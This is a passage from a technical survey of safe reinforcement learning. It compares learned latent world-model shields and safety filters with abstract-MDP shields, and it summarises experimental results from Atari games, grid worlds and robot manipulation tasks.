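All the shields described so far need a finite list of abstract states that a program can analyse in advance. A rival approach replaces the list with a latent world model, a neural network trained to encode each observation as a vector of numbers and predict how the agent's actions change that vector. Before the agent acts, a program runs the network forward a few steps and checks for accidents in the predicted future. In principle, nobody has to decide which facts about the environment belong in a safety model.

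### Looking ahead in the game itself

The approach grew out of a method that ran the environment's own program and so needed no learned model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games, such as not losing a life. They tested seven trained agents on each property from 30 starting points, and an agent passed only if it satisfied the property in every run. The agents passed 72 of 301 tests. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and all seven satisfied only four. Some failures were easy to avoid, such as in the shooting game Assault, where every agent let its gun overheat although it only had to stop firing.

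Their remedy was a shield that tries out actions in the emulator, the program that runs the game, and blocks any action that cannot lead to a safe sequence of a given length. With up to 18 actions per step and a horizon of five steps, the shield can have to check as many as 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. It usually checks far fewer, because it starts with the sequence the agent would choose anyway and tries others only if that one is unsafe.

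Giacobbe and colleagues added this shield to two of the agents. Both then satisfied every property whose violations always result from the ten frames of play just before them. Other properties require looking much further ahead. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin. For one of the agents, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run, with or without the shield.

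This shield makes exact predictions without an abstract MDP, but it requires a perfect simulator while the agent is running, which a robot on a street does not have.

### Latent shielding

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the emulator with a learned model and named the method latent shielding. They started from Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from images and practises inside it. To this they added a network that predicts from the latent vector whether a situation violates the safety specification. The shield works in five steps:

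1. The encoder combines the current image with a memory of earlier ones into a latent vector.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model generates several possible futures that begin with this action. The agent's own policy, plus a little random noise, chooses the later actions.
4. The violation network checks every state in these futures. The share of futures with at least one violation is the estimated risk.
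5. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds an acceptable one. If there is none, it picks an action at random.

The estimated risk assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after the current action, so a harmless action can look dangerous because the agent tends to take unsafe actions afterwards. It therefore differs from one minus the safety value, which assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action.

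In the image-based test, an agent crossed a grid to reach targets while avoiding red squares. It received 64 by 64 pixel colour images, which the encoder reduced to 230 numbers. The shield generated 20 futures of two steps each. The table shows averages over five trained agents, with 500 steps per episode. The last column gives results for a shield that looks ahead in the simulator itself.

| Grid | Measure | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
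|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same every time | Violations per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Same every time | Violations in training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Same every time | Test reward | 13,148 | 15,067 | 12,468 |
| Newly generated | Violations per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Newly generated | Violations in training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Newly generated | Test reward | 6,825 | 8,084 | 1,938 |

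After training, the latent shield cut violations by a factor of about seven on both kinds of grid. Some of this may be due to a penalty that the agent received in training whenever the shield intervened. During training on new grids, the shield prevented only 8% of violations. The model has to learn from violations before it can predict them. He and colleagues kept the shield switched off at first because an untrained violation network might mark every state as unsafe, preventing the exploration that would correct it.

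A small abstract MDP would probably have been enough for this task. The agent moves to a neighbouring square or stands still, so a shield can prevent every violation if it is given which of the four neighbours are red. There are only 16 such patterns. The latent shield had 230 numbers available and still allowed 4.5 violations per episode on new grids, but nobody had to specify that neighbouring squares matter.

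### More futures and a longer view

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) made the risk estimate more precise and extended it further into the future. They later called this approach approximate model-based shielding. The method generates 512 futures of 15 steps each. When the shield intervenes, a separate backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

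Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies IOALERGIA's merging test, gives the number of futures needed. If the futures come from the true dynamics, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as the number of futures m satisfies

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With 512 futures, the estimate is within 0.09 of the true value with more than 99.9% probability. The acceptable risk in the experiments was 10%. To allow for an error of 0.09, the shield let the agent act only if at least 99% of the futures were safe, so six or more violations among the 512 triggered the backup policy. The formula does not depend on the number of states or pixels, which makes sampling attractive for agents that work from images.

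Fifteen steps are about one second of play, and some dangers take longer to develop. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a conveyor belt carrying a robot into acid. A short look-ahead from the start of the belt does not reach the acid, and by the time it does, the robot can no longer get off. They therefore trained safety critics, networks that predict the total cost of future violations from a given state if the agent keeps to its policy. The shield adds a critic's prediction to the end of each simulated future, which is meant to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. It uses the lower of two critics' predictions because such networks tend to overestimate costs.

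With the settings used for Atari, an accurate critic would reveal only dangers that are almost certain beyond the simulated steps. A future counts as unsafe only if its predicted cost reaches about 97% of the cost of an immediate violation. If an accident after the fifteenth step has a 50% chance of happening, an accurate critic predicts about half the full cost, so the future counts as safe.

The results come from one training run of 40 million frames per game and method:

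| Game | Measure | No shield | Approximate shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Violations in training | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Assault | Best score | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | Violations in training | 15,697 | 4,889 |
| Seaquest | Best score | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest. With only one run each, chance could explain part of these differences, and Goodall and Belardinelli call the results preliminary. Thousands of violations remained in both games, so the method can reduce accidents in training but would not be acceptable where even one is too many.

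### What the sampling bound leaves out

The bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of futures. It assumes that the model's predictions are correct, but errors in the model add up over time. If each predicted step differs from the truth by 0.01 in total variation distance, the estimated risk over 15 steps can be wrong by up to 0.15, which is more than the 10% tolerance. Drawing more futures would not reduce this error, because it only estimates the model's prediction more precisely. Exact model checking also depends on the accuracy of its model, but it adds no sampling error, and the designer of a small MDP can test each transition separately.

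Goodall and Belardinelli left a bound for learned dynamics to future work in 2023, then proved one in *RECREG* (2026) for MDPs with a manageable number of states. If the shield looks H steps ahead and its risk estimate may be off by at most ε′, the learned probabilities must be within ε′/H of the true ones for every state and action. For ten steps and an error of 1%, that margin is 0.001. The number of visits required for each state and action grows with the number of states times (H/ε′)², and (H/ε′)² is already a million in this example.

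An agent that works from images almost never sees the same image twice, so it cannot collect data in this way. Goodall and Belardinelli note that their results still hold if the agent's learned dynamics are accurate enough, but they have no comparable way to verify this. The theorem works best for small models, which latent shielding was supposed to make unnecessary.

Their method, RECREG, also changes what the shield estimates. After the proposed action, the simulated futures follow the backup policy instead of the agent's own, which brings the estimate much closer to a safety value. RECREG also limits the total risk by giving each step a risk allowance and keeping the sum of the allowances within the limit. This prevents the risk from accumulating as it does when a shield judges each step separately, but it requires many more samples. A limit of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves an allowance of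 one in 100,000 per step. Establishing such a low risk with 99% confidence would take about 460,000 simulated futures without a violation. At the same confidence, 512 futures without a violation rule out only risks above about 0.9%.

Goodall and Belardinelli's other shielding method from 2026, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, avoids sampling. It models the environment with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The shield calculates how far the possible futures spread and checks that they stay within the safe region. At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any of the ten tasks, although they had some earlier, before the models were accurate.

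However, the agents with this stronger guarantee received at most 11 numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of images. The shield also depends heavily on prior knowledge, because it needs a backup controller and a region in which this controller is known to keep the system safe. In the task with 11 numbers, a simulated hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the robot stayed upright but the learned policy never controlled it.

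### What a safety label already contains

Latent shielding needs someone to label each recorded state as safe or unsafe. This is a weaker assumption than having an abstraction of the environment, as He and colleagues point out, but writing the labels can be a lot of work. Giacobbe and colleagues derived their labels from the number of lives, the score and the colours of particular pixels, and found the pixel rules by far the most laborious and error-prone.

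For Seaquest, the 2023 label depends on whether the submarine is at the surface, how much oxygen and how many divers it has, and whether an enemy has hit it. The 2017 shield by Alshiekh and colleagues takes almost the same inputs. Labels can also need memory. One of RECREG's rules for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and a hand-written automaton with 31 states checks this rule. A small model of the facts relevant to safety therefore still exists, but it is now part of the specification.

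Such a label still requires much less than an abstract MDP does, because it describes only what counts as a violation and the world model learns which actions lead to one. The label is also needed only during training, so it can come from a simulator or a sensor that the finished robot will not have, while an observation map has to work whenever the shield is running. This is probably the best argument for the latent approach when the input is an image.

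In Seaquest, RECREG earned more reward than the other methods tested, including approximate model-based shielding, and had a low violation rate under both rules. These results are better evidence than the 2023 results because they come from five training runs. But an agent without any safety method also had few violations of one of the rules, because that rule largely describes good play. RECREG was also tested on images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli report that, across the image-based tests, RECREG had fewer violations than similar methods and comparatively good rewards.

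*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need to fix the labels in advance. While the robot is running, the user specifies the hazard by providing an image of a situation to avoid. The filter can use this image because its training treats any image in the dataset as a possible hazard.

### Reachability in latent space

Roboticists have approached the same problem through reachability analysis, which calculates from which states a system can still avoid failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, brought it to latent world models. A classifier assigns each latent vector z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has occurred. The value of z is then

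$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where z′ is the latent vector that the world model predicts after action a. If the current margin is 5 but every action leads to a value of −1 or less, V(z) is at most −1: nothing has gone wrong yet, but failure is unavoidable. Like a safety value, V assumes the safest behaviour from now on. It measures the smallest margin along the way instead of a probability.

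A latent safety filter replaces the agent's proposed action with the safest one when the proposed action's value falls below a threshold. The filter's classifier still needs labels, and *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes how it learns from observations marked as failures.

An exact solution needs a grid over all possible states. In one experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the latent vector had 544 numbers. Even with two bins per number, the grid would have more than 10¹⁶³ cells. They therefore train another network to approximate V, using reinforcement learning inside the world model. The filter therefore depends on three learned parts (the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V), and an error in any of them can let a dangerous action through.

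The world model is least reliable where it has little data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that it can hallucinate there, for example by predicting a harmless outcome when the robot enters an unfamiliar region. The filter then becomes too optimistic and may fail to prevent even kinds of failure that were in its training data. A shield with an interval MDP instead becomes more cautious where it has little data.

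### Hazards that a camera barely shows

A latent vector can contain only what the encoder keeps from its input. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with heat. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. One world model used only a colour camera, and another also used a thermal camera. Both learned from 180 recorded lifts, with failure labels from the thermal images.

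With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift it in 17 of 20. Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for thermal images. This difference was hard to see from overall accuracy, because a simple classifier using the colour images was 87% accurate. The average of its accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

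They then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to predict the thermal images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the timing was still poor. It usually intervened earlier than the filter with a thermal camera, and at much more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting a pan prevents overheating, but it could not estimate the pan's temperature. Training with extra sensors can therefore give a filter the right action for a hidden hazard without enabling it to detect when the hazard is present.

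In a second experiment, the danger became visible only when it was too late. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A model with only a colour camera estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once. Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set a threshold for each filter, aiming to miss at most about 12% of spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed a spill 14% of the time. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed it 60% of the time and the camera-only filter 18%.

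An abstract MDP would not have solved either problem. A designer could add the states "wax too hot" and "bottle full", but a colour camera still could not identify them. The designer would, however, know that something was missing. Kim and colleagues use the term "known unknown" for a quantity that someone has named but cannot measure. In a latent model, the quantity may be absent altogether, and nothing in the model indicates this.

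### A small latent vector just for safety

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of the 2022 conjecture. It compared three ways of giving a filter information from the same images. A ball had to reach a goal in a small maze with a randomly placed block. Sensors measured the ball's position and velocity, but only the camera showed the block. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

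The first filter used the latent vector of a world model trained without safety labels. The second used a world model trained with the labels. Mootz and colleagues say that SafeDreamer, a 2024 system by Huang and colleagues, has the same design. The third filter used a much smaller latent vector from its own encoder, which was trained only on safety. Mootz and colleagues set each threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazards.

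| Measure | Ordinary world model | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in latent vector | 192 | 192 | 20 |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The smallest vector gave the best results. The ordinary world model had discarded almost all information about the block. In a test of 600 pairs of scenes, the two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made an action dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter with the safety encoder distinguished 86%. The table also shows that a filter can meet an average guarantee and still fail much more often on some hazards. The ordinary model's filter met its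 target of about 2% overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that only the camera could reveal.

The safety encoder did not outperform the other two filters on every measure. With it, 6% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two and 37% without a filter. It also had a different network architecture, so its training objective may not explain the whole difference. The results come from a single maze.

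Mootz and colleagues also tried something closer to an abstract MDP. They sorted the 20-number vectors into 100 clusters and the actions into nine groups, then made one decision for each of the 900 combinations. This filter refused 42–44% of safe actions, while the filter that used the vectors directly refused 16%. The clustered filter also accepted somewhat fewer hazards. A short description of what matters for safety was therefore enough, but reducing it to 100 states made the filter much more conservative.

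That result does not rule out abstract MDPs. The clusters grouped similar vectors without regard to their risks, and a single recorded hazard blocked an entire combination. Doubling the number of clusters to 200 helped, reducing the share of safe training actions that fell into a combination with a hazard from about 45% to 37%. The researchers also did not learn how actions lead from one cluster to another, so they had no MDP to analyse.

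### How the two approaches compare

None of these studies compares a shield built on a concise abstract MDP with a latent shield on the same image-based task. The closest case is Seaquest, where researchers have tried both. The 2017 shield had no violations, while the 2023 latent shield had 4,889. But the 2017 shield got its inputs from the simulator and did not have to prevent hits by enemies. The gap therefore mostly reflects that the 2017 shield was given the relevant facts, while the latent shield had to learn them.

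An abstract MDP with the right states can make better use of data, because situations that share a state also share their data. On the newly generated grids, the latent shield had about 14,000 violations in training and still made mistakes, although 16 patterns would have been enough. A world model has the advantage when nobody knows the right states, because it can learn from raw recordings and generalize between situations that are similar but not identical. Both approaches need data about accidents unless someone supplies the dangerous transitions in advance.

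The guarantees of both approaches depend on assumptions. An abstract MDP needs the right states, accurate probability ranges and a correct reading of the current state. Each is hard to ensure for images, but people can examine them one at a time. The guarantee for a latent model requires accurate predictions in every situation the agent might enter. A low average prediction error on test data does not establish this. Conformal calibration avoids assumptions about the dynamics, but it needs calibration data that match the situations where the filter will be used. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left calibration on a planner's actions to future work.

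Most of the work in using an abstract MDP comes before the agent starts, in designing or learning the states and computing the safety values. After that, the shield only has to look up an action. Approximate shielding simulates 512 × 15 = 7,680 steps for every decision, although a graphics processor can run many in parallel. An agent such as Dreamer already has a world model, so the method needs little extra training. The number of states in an abstract MDP multiplies when more objects or continuous quantities matter. The latent approach avoids this, though the world model still has to learn how they interact.

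An abstract MDP is much easier to inspect than a latent model. An engineer who reads the list of states for a road can notice that ice is missing. With a latent model, a person can still watch the futures that led the shield to intervene, because the network can turn latent vectors back into images. He and colleagues found that their model predicted ten frames accurately, and they regard such images as a way to explain the shield's decisions. But a model can produce a convincing image and still predict the danger wrongly. In the wax experiment, the model with only a colour camera correctly predicted what lifting the pan would look like but wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat.
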